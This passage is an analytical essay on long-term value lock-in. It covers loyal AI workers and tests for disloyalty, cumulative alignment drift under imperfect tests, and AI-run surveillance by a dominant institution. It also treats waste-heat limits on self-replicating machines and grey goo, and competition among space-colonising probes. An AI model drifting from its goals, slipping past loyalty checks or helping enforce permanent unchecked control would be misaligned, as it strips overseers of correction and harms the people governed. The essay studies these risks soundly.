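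Forethought proposes supervising any system that meets such an input and inspecting its workings for signs of disloyalty. Using numbers it calls made up, it estimates that having an AI model analyse all of its own components would cost within a few orders of magnitude of the cost of training it. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay could eventually build highly transparent systems. The case for loyal workers depends quite heavily on this prediction about future research.

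The risk from imperfect tests could add up over time, as it can for a single agent that keeps rewriting itself. If the institution modifies its workers once a year, one modification in 1,000 weakens their loyalty, and testing catches 99% of those, the chance of at least one undetected harmful change within 100,000 years is about 63%. Using three independent tests that each catch 99% of harmful changes would reduce this to about one in 10,000. Running the same test three times would not catch the kinds of changes that the test cannot detect.

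In a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Westover, Khandelwal and a co-author propose an "Alignment Drift Hypothesis", which holds that an aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if people select the modifications using fixed but unreliable measures of alignment. They do not think this always happens, and resets would undo many of the bad changes. But if a flawed worker passes its tests and becomes the new standard version, later resets will restore the flaw.

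Whether resets protect a locked-in order is also disputed. Formation Research, which studies lock-in risks, accepts that digital systems could preserve their values without error, but it proposes restarts to end a bad lock-in. A restarted ruler would have outdated knowledge of the world, which could give others an opportunity to take power.

Whether a reset strengthens or weakens the institution seems to depend on how many AI systems it affects. If a tenth of the systems reset each night, the rest can keep watch and bring them up to date, but if all of them restart together, none are left to defend the institution.

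### Why earlier regimes fell

No government has lasted anywhere near a million years. Forethought looks at four common reasons governments fail and argues that each could stop applying.

Foreign powers ended many past regimes. Nazi Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years, when it lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire had stood for about a century when the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also destabilise a state without fighting. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Japan almost gave up guns during its long isolation and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no foreign neighbours unless it encountered an alien civilisation.

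Rulers also die, and their successors want different things. Formation Research cites North Korea, where successive leaders have differed in personality, health and competence despite efforts to keep the regime the same. AI rulers would not age, and backups would protect them from assassination.

It is unclear how much this would help. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Forethought also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both can be true, because dictators can lose power in many ways, while a regime that survives long enough will always face a succession.

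Revolts come in two kinds. In the first, soldiers or officials turn on the government or stand aside while others do, which cannot happen if loyal AI systems replace those soldiers and officials. In the second, the people win despite resistance from the government's supporters, which is implausible when the government is vastly more powerful than the people.

New technologies can also favour new values. Farming brought people into larger settlements, which probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Changes like these would stop once a civilisation had invented every major technology. They might stop mattering sooner if one institution were so far ahead that no invention would let a rival catch up.

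Hanson thinks it is far too hasty to infer stable values from immortality. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he notes that firms, clubs, cities and nations do not die of old age, yet their values often change a great deal. Software can be copied forever too, but its values often change and it consistently "rots", the programmers' term for becoming harder to maintain after years of alterations. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson notes that empires and legal systems also tend to decay, and asks whether global governance would do the same or keep renewing itself as open, competitive industries do.

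The Forethought design avoids part of this problem. Firms and old programs decay partly because they adapt to one problem after another, until their parts are too entangled for anyone to replace one cleanly. A stored judge does not adapt, so a fresh copy is as good as it was on the first day, but the institution around it will accumulate precedents, briefing methods, lists of forbidden arguments and tests for its workers. It cannot reset all of these without losing the knowledge it needs to run the modern world. A dominant institution also has no competitor to replace it if it becomes inefficient, so it could decay for a long time before anything forced it to change.

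History is therefore fairly weak evidence on either side. Forethought claims only that past instability does not count strongly against future stability, which seems right, because every past government depended on mortal people with goals of their own. However, an AI-run institution without these known causes of failure might still have new ones.

### When nobody can challenge the institution

The fourth premise begins with a dominant institution, an organisation with uncontested military and economic power over the region it governs. To show that such an institution could keep its power, Forethought describes an extreme case in which a loyal AI system watches everyone all the time.

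In 2022, renting eight AI chips cost about $10 an hour. Forethought estimates that together they could do at least roughly as much computation as a human brain. At that price, using them to watch one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people would cost $700 trillion, roughly seven times the world's annual output at the time.

The argument therefore depends on computing getting much cheaper. Forethought estimates that its price has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At the slower rate, the cost would fall to about $20 trillion after two decades, and at the faster rate to about $2.3 trillion after one. Advanced AI would probably also make the world much richer, so constant surveillance looks affordable for such an institution.

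The institution would probably not need to go so far. Forethought thinks it mainly has to stop others from acquiring weapons that could destroy or defeat it, and from leaving to build a rival society in space. It might also have to suppress some ideas, but only if its own AI systems were vulnerable to them. Forethought is most uncertain about cybersecurity, since a single hack might do worldwide damage when one organisation runs everything.

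Hanson questions how anyone would gain such dominance in the first place. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he says the only scenario MacAskill offers that seems sufficient is one in which a single AI rapidly becomes more capable than all of humanity, and he has long been sceptical of that scenario. He also warns that a central power strong enough to limit competition, even for the sake of careful moral reflection, could itself cause lock-in.

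His first criticism applies less directly to Forethought, whose argument is conditional on dominance. Forethought argues that such an institution could last if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it. It suggests that one reason they might agree is that rival governments could design AI systems around a compromise between their goals and give those systems the power to enforce it, so the governments wouldn't have to trust each other to keep the deal. Until they reached such a deal, though, there would still be several powers with different goals.

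If there are several powers, a society's overall values can change even if no agent's values do. Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, expects drift through competition and changes in who has influence, even if designers protect each AI's values from change. Suppose two groups of machines start with equal resources, one with the goal of making bolts and the other with the goal of making nails, and neither ever changes its goal. If the bolt group grows by 2% a year and the nail group by 1%, the bolt group will have about 19,000 times the nail group's resources after 1,000 years.

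Tomasik discusses a reply from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Today, owners of wealth have to pay workers whose values they do not control. If machines that shared the owners' values did the work instead, more of the income would continue to serve those values. Someone who began with 10% of the world's resources could then expect to keep about 10% on average.

Tomasik points out, and Christiano accepts, that this would hold only in expectation. Some people invest in Google and others in Pets.com, an online shop that soon went bankrupt. Wars and revolutions also redistribute wealth, and not at random, since other groups may form a coalition against whichever group is growing strongest, or side with that group. Suppose ten groups begin with equal shares and their fortunes keep fluctuating like a fair gamble. Each group's expected share stays at 10%, as predicted, but eventually one of them,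 with equal chances for each, will hold nearly everything.

Forethought avoids these dynamics by assuming that one coalition has already won. A difference of one percentage point in growth should then not matter, because the winner can stop rivals from growing. This seems a good answer to Hanson's point about influence, but the argument now depends almost entirely on a condition that nobody has yet met. It also assumes that the winning coalition will not split into groups that interpret the goal differently.

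### A ball that finds a hole

Tomasik thinks that, by default, we should expect values to keep changing. A medieval peasant might be horrified by modern attitudes to religion and sex, and human values differ even more from those of our fish ancestors. He imagines a small mammal 50 million years ago that notices tails getting longer and predicts the trend will continue. People who expect the recent growth of compassion to last may be making the same mistake. He thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who believes present values will last when earlier ones did not.

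He also offers an opposing argument, comparing a civilisation to a golf ball rolling randomly around a course. The ball may roll for a very long time, but if it falls into a hole, it stays there until something knocks it out. Goal preservation may be such a hole, since a society that robustly protects its goals will also protect its means of protecting them.

For example, suppose that each year a changing society has a one-in-10,000 chance of becoming stable, and a stable one has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming changeable again. A changing society then has a 63% chance of becoming stable within 10,000 years, and in the long run it spends about 99% of its time stable. We can infer little about this from the fact that values have always changed so far, because a society that has not yet become stable will have seen only change.

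Forethought uses similar reasoning to argue that society will probably stabilise some of its features eventually. It adds that the institution need not be very stable at the start. The founders could first build one that will probably last a few decades, then use that time to extend its expected life to a few centuries, and so on.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a lasting stable state is possible. If no method of preserving goals works well enough, the yearly chance of becoming stable is zero, however long one waits. Tomasik himself notes that a system might never reach a stable state, or might easily be knocked out of one.

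The argument also does not favour any particular values. Tomasik expects a lot of drift before any lock-in, perhaps enough to make the final values almost completely alien to people today. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if, out of all the life in Earth's history, our century's values lasted. That is a reasonable starting point, though good evidence that the first generation to build advanced AI can fix its goals could outweigh it.

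Forethought thinks that an institution could, more likely than not, practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. It also thinks that a society could, more likely than not, be stable for a trillion years, barring alien contact. It regards its weaker claim, that such a society is at least 20% likely to be feasible, as fairly robust. Tomasik leans towards thinking goal preservation is pretty hard, though he allows that there may be clever solutions.

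These views conflict less than they seem to, because Forethought is asking what an institution could do if it were willing to sacrifice almost anything else. Dai argued in the comments on the Forethought report that if the only way to lock in a goal sacrifices 99% of the universe's potential value, that loss matters more than whether lock-in is technically feasible. The town could protect its democracy from the 10,000 copies by permanently banning new technology and difficult arguments, but its founders might not think that worth doing.

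## Energy and waste heat limits on replicators on one planet

Even an institution with no rivals has to power its machines and remove their waste heat. Suppose each bolt machine weighs 1,000 tonnes, runs on a megawatt of nuclear power and builds one copy of itself a year. The number of machines then doubles every year, so one machine becomes about a billion in 30 years. After 63 years they would weigh more than the Earth, so the doubling has to stop before then.

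Heat stops the growth much sooner. Each doubling takes as much new matter as all the earlier ones together and doubles the power the machines draw. A little of that energy stays in the finished steel, but nearly all of it turns into heat, and a planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space.

*The Top-Down Complexity* (Mandrysz and Mielczarek, 2017) compares a planet to a heat engine running between the hot Sun and cold space. For each photon of sunlight it receives, the planet emits about 20 infrared photons, which together carry roughly 20 times the entropy. The planet emits about as much energy as it receives, but in a form that can do much less work. Plants and animals depend on this exchange.

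### The planet's heat balance

A planet's temperature settles where it radiates as much energy as it takes in:

σT^4 = S(1 − A)/4 + F

S is the strength of the sunlight, A is the share the planet reflects, and F is the heat that machines add per square metre. The 4 appears because a sphere has four times the area of the disc that catches the light. σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and T is the effective temperature, which describes how much heat the planet radiates to space.

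*Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), a study of growing energy use on Earth-like planets, uses a solar flux (S) of 1,360 watts per square metre and an albedo (A) of 0.3. With these values, Earth absorbs 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, and its effective temperature (T) is about 255 K, or −18 °C. Greenhouse gases keep the surface warmer than that. T rises as the fourth root of the total heat Earth radiates, so adding 1%, or 1.2 × 10^15 watts, of waste heat raises T by about 0.25%, or 0.6 K. The surface would probably warm more, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas.

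People used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of 2.1 × 10^13 watts. That is less than 0.02% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, but it would reach 1% after only about six doublings.

| Extra heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Rise in effective temperature | Doublings from 2022 energy use | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 K | 5.9 | 206 |
| 10% | 6 K | 9.2 | 322 |
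| 100% | 48 K | 12.5 | 439 |

Slower growth only postpones this. *Waste Heat and Habitability* finds that if energy use grows 1% a year, a planet like Earth becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. The bolt machines make it uninhabitable much sooner, because their waste heat reaches the 1% level after 30 years and equals the heat the planet absorbs from the Sun seven years later.

How much replicators warm a planet depends heavily on their energy source. Fossil fuels and nuclear power add heat to what the Sun supplies. Sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway turns into heat whether or not it drives a machine first, so solar-powered replicators warm the planet only by absorbing light that it would have reflected. If they covered the whole Earth in black panels, the planet's temperature would rise by about 24 K. Their power could then grow no further, because they would already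 be absorbing all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Machines may also tolerate temperatures that would kill all living things. If the bolt machines still worked with T at 400 K, above the boiling point of water, they could give off about 500 times as much heat as at the 1% level. That is only nine doublings, or nine more years of growth.

The same balance limits how much machinery can run at once. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), Robert Freitas used it to derive a cap on the total mass of active nanorobots (microscopic robots) on Earth. The bolt machines draw one watt per kilogram, so the 1% level allows about 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms of them. Machines that drew a thousand times as much power per kilogram could have only a thousandth of that mass.

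### Robots that eat the biosphere

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) applies the heat balance to nanorobots that turn living matter into more nanorobots, a scenario nicknamed "grey goo". Living matter would suit such robots because it supplies both carbon and fuel, whereas ordinary rock contains very little usable energy.

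If heat were no obstacle, replicators could turn all the carbon in the world's biomass into robots in about two hours. This estimate starts with one robot of the smallest kind in the paper, which has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in 100 seconds. The world's biomass is about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, of which 23% is carbon. Wind would need about a month to carry the robots around the world from a single place, though releasing them at many sites would shorten that. A shortage of sulphur could also slow the copying by up to 41 times.

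Waste heat is the stricter limit on replicators. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of robots gives off 100 megajoules. Fifty million tonnes of robots, doubling in 100 seconds, would then release 5 × 10^16 watts of heat, enough to raise the Earth in his model from 281 K to 300 K. At that point they would have converted only about 0.001% of the Earth's biomass. To keep the Earth at 300 K, they would have to hold their total heat output constant, so each further doubling would take twice as long as the one before.

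His times for the last doubling show how much the robots could gain by running hot:

| Earth's temperature in the model | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 285 K | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 373 K (water boils) | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas concludes that self-replicating robots would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere if they worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4 °C, which he took to be near the threshold for immediate detection. Faster robots would be hotter, so people would notice them sooner.

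The 20-month figure does not fit the rest of the paper very well. In the table it is the time for the last doubling alone, and according to the text the whole heat-limited phase takes about twice as long, which would be over three years. However, the table seems to count 100 megajoules for every kilogram of biomass, or 5 × 10^23 joules in total, even though the last doubling converts only half the biomass. A warming of 4 °C allows about 10^16 watts of extra heat, which would take 19 months to add up to 5 × 10^23 joules. So 20 months is about right for converting all the biomass, given the paper's assumptions.

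A bigger problem is that Freitas estimates the biomass holds only about 10^23 joules, so robots powered by it could not release five times as much. He acknowledges that chemical energy alone might not be enough to convert everything. If only the carbon ends up in robots, they would release about 1.2 × 10^23 joules of heat, which is close to what the biomass could supply. With the same 4 °C limit, they would then finish in four or five months.

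The warming is also uncertain, because the formula assumes that the planet has settled at its new temperature. Freitas calculates that the oceans and land could in principle absorb the heat from burning the whole biosphere and warm by only about 0.01 K. He argues that this would not happen, because air conducts heat poorly and most of the heat would stay near the robots. If so, satellites might detect hot patches before the global average temperature changed much.

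Peter McCluskey objected that the robots could destroy the biosphere without converting all of it. They could turn 10% of the biomass into copies and store the rest in a "stomach", which would let the destruction spread about ten times faster while producing the same amount of heat. The heat limit is therefore a better guide to how fast replicators can multiply than to how fast they can do damage.

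Robots that run on sunlight reach a different limit. Freitas describes airborne robots that take their carbon from the air and double freely until they begin to shade one another, after about two days in his example. The population then grows by a constant 140,000 tonnes a second, because it already catches all the available light.

Nobody has built any of these machines, so their size, copying time and ability to digest every kind of living matter are guesses based on paper designs. The times in the table are proportional to the figure of 100 megajoules, which comes from Eric Drexler, the engineer who first warned about grey goo. Drexler thought nearly reversible chemistry might in theory reduce this figure to 0.1 megajoules, but Freitas knew of no design that could do this.

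### The least heat a copy can give off

Copying may have to produce a minimum amount of heat, whatever the replicator's design. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, derived such a minimum from the fact that copying is much more likely than its reverse. The more likely a process is compared with its reverse, the more entropy it must produce.

Let g be the rate at which each replicator copies itself, and δ the rate at which a new copy decays back into the exact ingredients that went into it. In a short time dt, the chance of a copy appearing is g dt, and the chance of that copy reverting is δ dt. The total entropy produced by one act of copying, in units of Boltzmann's constant k, then satisfies

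Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

A population grows only if g is larger than δ, so growth always produces some entropy. If the replicator's ingredients and products have about the same entropy, all the entropy produced must leave as heat, at least kT ln(g/δ) per copy, where T is now the temperature of the surroundings.

The bound implies that a replicator must dissipate more energy if it grows fast and makes durable copies. In one of England's examples, an RNA molecule copies itself in about an hour by forming a single chemical bond. The bond lasts about four years, so the reaction must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and it releases about 10. A DNA bond lasts around 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16, so the same reaction could not copy DNA at that speed.

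He then estimated the minimum heat released when *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium that can divide every 20 minutes, replicates. No one has observed a bacterium turning back into nutrients, so he used the chance that all 1.6 billion peptide bonds in its proteins would break spontaneously. This gave a minimum of about 42 kT per bond. The measured heat is 220 kT per bond, less than six times the minimum. An earlier version of the paper, England's *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), estimated the reverse process differently and put the ratio below three.

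The measured heat is about 5 megajoules per kilogram of dry bacteria, a twentieth of what Freitas assumed for his robots. The comparison slightly favours the bacteria, because they grew in a rich broth that supplied many of their parts ready-made. But if robots were this efficient, every time in the 100-megajoule column would be 20 times shorter.

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that the bound does not apply to decay in the usual sense. When a bacterium dies, it breaks down into waste by a separate process instead of turning back into sugar and oxygen, and physics sets no general relation between the speed of that process and the heat released by copying.

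Kolchinsky also shows that a replicator cannot both copy itself and revert to its ingredients at fixed rates per individual. If a replicator speeds up the reaction that makes another, it also speeds up the reverse reaction, so the rate of reversal grows at least as the square of the population. If reversal instead happened mainly without other replicators taking part, new replicators would also form mainly that way, so they would not really be copies.

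The bound is still very weak when calculated with a real death rate. About 5 in 10,000 *E. coli* die per generation, which gives a minimum dissipation of only 7.6 kT for a whole bacterium. That is less than the energy from one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, and about one 50-billionth of what a bacterium actually dissipates.

This objection seems right, and it matters for lock-in because a bolt machine will rust or wear out long before it turns back into ore. Even if the bound did apply, durability would require fairly little extra heat, since the minimum heat grows only with the logarithm of a bond's lifetime. Making a bond last a million times longer would add about 14 kT to the minimum, which is small compared with the 220 kT per bond that *E. coli* already gives off.

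### Growing and lasting

When g equals δ, the population stops growing and England's minimum falls to zero, as *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) points out. A real population of constant size still needs energy to run and replace its machines, but it needs about the same amount every year.

Suppose the bolt machines stop multiplying at 1.2 billion, the number the 1% level allows. If each lasts a century, they must build 12 million replacements a year. Their heat output then stays constant, and so does the planet's temperature.

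The replicators could also preserve their goal with far fewer machines. The backup scheme described earlier needs only 15 copies when it is a trillion years old. Fifteen machines at full power draw 15 megawatts, about 80 million times less than the 1% level. Less than half a square kilometre of solar panels in a reasonably sunny place could supply that.

Replicators that feed on living matter could last in a similar way if they ate slowly. Freitas estimates that the biosphere can regrow between 0.4% and 10% of its mass each year. Replicators that ate less than the amount regrown could keep feeding without using up the biosphere.

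Stopping at the limit requires some control over the copies, though. If a fault makes one of the 1.2 billion machines keep copying itself past the limit, and its line doubles every year, it will have about a billion descendants after 30 years, and the planet's extra heat will have nearly doubled. Competing groups of machines have a similar problem, because a group that stops growing leaves more room for the others.

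A single agent with a fixed goal can plan for the limit and slow its growth in time. But if its goal is to make as many bolts as possible, it also has a reason to send machines to other planets. Even an agent that never wants to grow will need another source of energy when the Sun fades.

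## Competition among self-replicating space colonisers

Suppose the bolt machines leave for other stars, and so does a second kind of machine, the copier, which is built from the same plans but has no goal file. Copiers turn whatever they reach into more copiers and send them on. Both kinds head for the same stars, and whichever lands first keeps the star. The bolt machines may be so occupied with this race that they never make any bolts.

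Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled what space would look like after a wave of alien colonists had passed through. He assumed the wave had run long enough for selection to decide how the colonists at the front behave. In his model, "seeds" land at "oases", such as stars, and grow colonies that later launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to a star before landing there.

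When the stars ahead are all empty, the average colony founds this many new ones:

G = R(T − x/v) / (C × A)

Here x is the distance a seed flies, v is its speed and T is the time from one landing to the next. The colony has T − x/v to grow, and R is the resources it has built up by the end of that time. C is the resources needed to build one seed, which are greater for faster or tougher seeds. A is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive the flight.

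A lineage advances at an average speed of x/T. The colonists at the front are those whose choices maximise x/T while keeping G at 1 or more. If colonies at the front founded two new colonies each, some could pull ahead by launching a little earlier and founding slightly fewer, and their descendants would become the new front. This continues until G falls to 1.

For example, suppose the next star is ten light years away, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and only one in 1,000 survives the 20-year flight. A new colony has the resources to build one seed and doubles those resources every ten years, so it can build 1,000 after about a century. If it launches them then, its lineage covers ten light years every 120 years, with one surviving seed per colony. Waiting another ten years gives two survivors per colony but adds ten years at every star. If colonies launch ten years sooner, the lineage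 halves in number each generation and dies out.

Colonists at the front grow enormously at each star and lose nearly all of that growth between stars. They will also devote a lot of resources to making their seeds tougher. If the danger per light year is constant, halving it raises a one-in-a-million chance of survival to one in a thousand. On the same assumption, Hanson calculates that a trillion plain seeds are worth no more than a million seeds that penetrate twice as well.

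In Hanson's model, colonists use up resources to move faster and have no use for material that cannot help their descendants reach new stars first. Those who fall behind want to launch again as soon as they can. Hanson compares the wave of colonisation to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Much starlight and stellar matter might remain after the wave passes because they cannot support fast enough growth.

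A slower wave could then use what the first one left. Hanson names this as perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis.

### What one per cent costs

Now suppose the bolt machines spend 1% of their growth in each generation on bolts, while the copiers spend everything on copies. For every copier in the next generation, there are 0.99 as many bolt machines as before. After 1,000 generations the ratio has shrunk by

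0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

The ratio of bolt machines to copiers has fallen to about 0.004% of its initial value. If the two groups started out equal in number, only about one machine in 23,000 still makes bolts, although no bolt machine has ever changed its goal.

At a frontier the loss is more abrupt, because a colony that arrives second gets nothing. In the earlier example, a colony that spends 1% of its resources on bolts takes 53 days longer to build its 1,000 seeds. After 1,000 generations its lineage is 145 years behind, which is longer than a full cycle of flight and growth, so the copiers have already taken every star it aims for.

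Hanson's result holds only if colonists' values vary or mutate enough, colonies act independently, and the colonisation wave travels far before meeting another. Hanson (2008) later argued that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Without coordination, competition determines which strategies and goals prevail.

### Racing first and making bolts later

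Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the Forethought report, replied in 2012 that having a goal need not put the machines at anything like a 1% disadvantage. The bolt machines can copy themselves as fast as the copiers while there are stars to claim, and make their bolts afterwards. Until then, the only difference is that they carry a goal file. A probe needs a huge store of data anyway, so the file might add a billionth to it and slow the probe by perhaps a trillionth. While the copiers travelled ten billion light years, the bolt machines would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, which would matter far less than random differences between flights.

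Because space is expanding, colonisers can reach only a finite number of galaxies, so their race ends before a handicap of one part in a trillion matters. Over an unlimited distance, a coloniser with even that small a handicap would lose.

Shulman also argued that error correction removes most of the variation that selection depends on. If every bolt machine carries an identical file, they all have the same goal, and selection cannot favour a slightly greedier one.

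A reader of Shulman's reply pointed out that the plan requires patience. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much self-control. The plan also doesn't avoid the waste. If the copiers dismantle whole solar systems to gain speed, machines following the plan must do the same wherever it makes a noticeable difference. But they can stop earlier, because extra speed gains them less as fewer unclaimed stars remain.

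Another reader worried that colonists might have to devote all their resources to defence. Shulman thought the distances between stars would help, but he granted that defence could interfere with very slow plans, such as drawing energy from a star system over trillions of years. The owner might have to use the energy quickly instead, which would be a serious sacrifice for an agent trying to last.

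Hanson and Shulman seem to be right about different situations:

| | A colony can hold its star | Others can seize the star |
|---|---|---|
| One founder | There is no race, so the goal survives and little goes to waste | Only mutants and rebels threaten the goal, but someone must watch for them |
| Many founders | Patient agents keep roughly their starting share, minus what the race uses up | Stopping to make bolts is never safe, and selection favours growth and weapons |

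Shulman's reply is strongest when a colony can keep control of its star. Even then, if bolt machines began with half the frontier, they would end up with about half the stars, and the copiers would have the rest.

### Mutants along one line and mutants anywhere

A single founder can still end up with rivals if copying introduces errors. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that self-copying probes could explore the whole galaxy. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that no wise civilisation would build them, because a mutation might remove the limits on their reproduction and lead them to convert the galaxy into more probes. Tipler had already conceded the danger, but he thought that designers, who have the foresight that evolution lacks, could build in checks so that a faulty copy would never work.

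Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, sided with Tipler and compared probes with human cells. Sending a probe to every star in the galaxy takes about 10^11 replications, while a human body goes through about 10^16 cell divisions in a lifetime. So even if probes were no better than cells at preventing runaway growth, the risk for the whole galaxy would be a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer.

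Based on the roughly 40% of people who develop cancer, the risk of runaway probes is about four in a million per galaxy. Fast probes could reach some four billion galaxies, and at this rate about 16,000 of those galaxies would have runaway probes.

The risk of a changed goal therefore depends on whether we consider one line of descent or all the probes. If the number of probes starts at one and doubles every generation, it takes about 73 generations to reach 10^22 probes, or roughly ten for every star in those galaxies. Suppose each copying has a 10^−15 chance of changing the goal in a way that passes every check. No probe is more than 73 copyings away from the first, so the chance that a given probe has inherited a changed goal is less than one in ten trillion. But the probes have made about 10^22 copies in total, so we should expect about ten million such mutations.

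If mutants reproduce no faster than other probes, the risk per line is the more useful figure, since it is also the expected share of probes with the wrong goal. Most of the ten million mutations happen in the last few generations, so each affects few descendants. But if one mutant could outgrow or defeat all its neighbours, ten million mutations would be far too many.

Error correction can reduce both risks. The bolt machine's scheme from earlier, with nine copies of every bit and yearly repair, is more than enough for one machine but far too weak for 10^22 of them. Adding copies solves this cheaply:

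| Copies of each bit | Expected errors in a billion years, one machine | Expected errors in a billion years, 10^22 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.3 × 10^−7 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| 13 | 1.7 × 10^−18 | 17,000 |
| 15 | 6.4 × 10^−24 | 0.06 |
| 17 | 2.4 × 10^−29 | 2.4 × 10^−7 |

Tipler and Shulman look right about random, independent damage to a stored file, but not about shared flaws or goals that drift through learning.

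Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that mutant probes might prey on other probes and stop the expansion. Wiley replied that a predator could not easily catch probes that fly outwards at full speed and pause only to copy themselves, since it would have to pause too. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022), which adapts the standard equations for predators and prey, likewise concludes that mutated probes cannot explain why we see no alien probes.

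These arguments apply more strongly to the front of the wave than to the stars behind it, where bolt machines have stopped moving and make bolts. These settled machines would need to recognise and destroy mutants. The discussion in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) allows a probe to count slightly mutated relatives as "self", much as a body tolerates small differences between its cells. Too wide a tolerance would let through machines with altered goals, but narrowing it too far would lead the bolt machines to attack faithful machines that merely have a different furnace.

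### Wear that no checksum detects

A probe can also copy its file perfectly and build a bad machine from it. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, compared probes with ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins. Ribosomes themselves contain proteins, so they build parts of the next ribosomes, and slightly faulty ones may build worse ones. If their accuracy is below a critical level, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins. Above that level, where living cells normally stay, the error rate stabilises. The critical level resembles Eigen's error threshold, except that the errors build up in the machinery while the description stays intact.

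Kowald illustrated the danger with a toy model. After n generations, a probe works at a fraction S(n) = q^n of its original quality, and the time it needs to copy itself is

T(n) = k / (S(n) − Sd)

where Sd is the quality at which copying stops altogether. He chose a 5% loss per generation, so q = 0.95, and set Sd at 0.1 and k at 425, which makes the first copying take 500 years. The stars are five light years apart and the probes fly at 1% of the speed of light. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in 114,000. After 45 generations, at 225 light years, they can no longer build a working probe.

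The breakdown follows from the assumption that quality always falls. Kowald concedes that engineers could build a probe above the critical accuracy, which would go on copying itself indefinitely, but he argues that nobody would want to. In his view, builders who live for at most a few thousand years care about nearby stars, and a quick, slightly inaccurate probe is better for reaching those than a slow, precise one.

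An agent that wants its goal to last a billion years has good reason to spend resources on precision, though mortal builders may not. It can also avoid passing errors from parent to child by having each new machine check its rulers against the wavelength of light from a known atom. Competition with other replicators discourages such checks, because a lineage that slows down to inspect its parts may reach the next star after its rivals.

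In Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), a working metallurgist raises a more basic doubt, asking whether anyone has drawn up a complete process for turning asteroid rock into finished iron machine parts without supplies from Earth, and whether any material could survive 10,000 years of travel. These open questions don't prove that such probes are impossible. But an error-correcting code doesn't answer them, and both need good answers before the bolt machines can leave.

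### From one star to every galaxy

With Kowald's hops of five light years, self-replicating probes would take 20,000 generations to cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a way to reach billions of galaxies in one generation.

The plan in "Eternity in Six Hours" begins with machines that take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Each batch of collectors powers the removal of more rock, so the work speeds up, and under the paper's assumptions Mercury is gone after 31 years. Launchers near the Sun then fire probes directly at every galaxy within reach. Each probe carries a 30-gram self-copying payload and a rocket to slow it down on arrival.

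| Rocket | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Probe mass | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to gather the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The times assume that all the swarm's power goes to the launches. If the payload weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, gathering the energy would take about 900 to 11,000 years, which is still very short on a cosmic scale.

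Armstrong and Sandberg use this plan to answer Hanson. His selection effect needs many generations of short hops, but their probes can reach every star in as few as two steps, first to a galaxy and then to the stars within it. A lineage that loses 1% of its relative share per step would then lose only 2% in total. Turning a 30-gram payload into industry on the scale of a solar system takes many more rounds of copying, perhaps 80 doublings, but these happen around one star, where the machines can inspect each other.

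The plan depends on several guesses, and Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust one of the weakest. At 99% of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram hits as hard as a grenade. They calculate that one probe in 31 would survive the longest flight, so they allow 40 probes for each galaxy. If there were ten times as many dangerous specks, about one in 700 trillion would survive. Launching more probes would not help if their shared design had a part that fails in the first billion years of flight.

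A later forum post argues for a more efficient way to colonise other galaxies that is in many ways closer to Hanson's picture. If the post is right, a race might push colonists back towards more generations and more selection.

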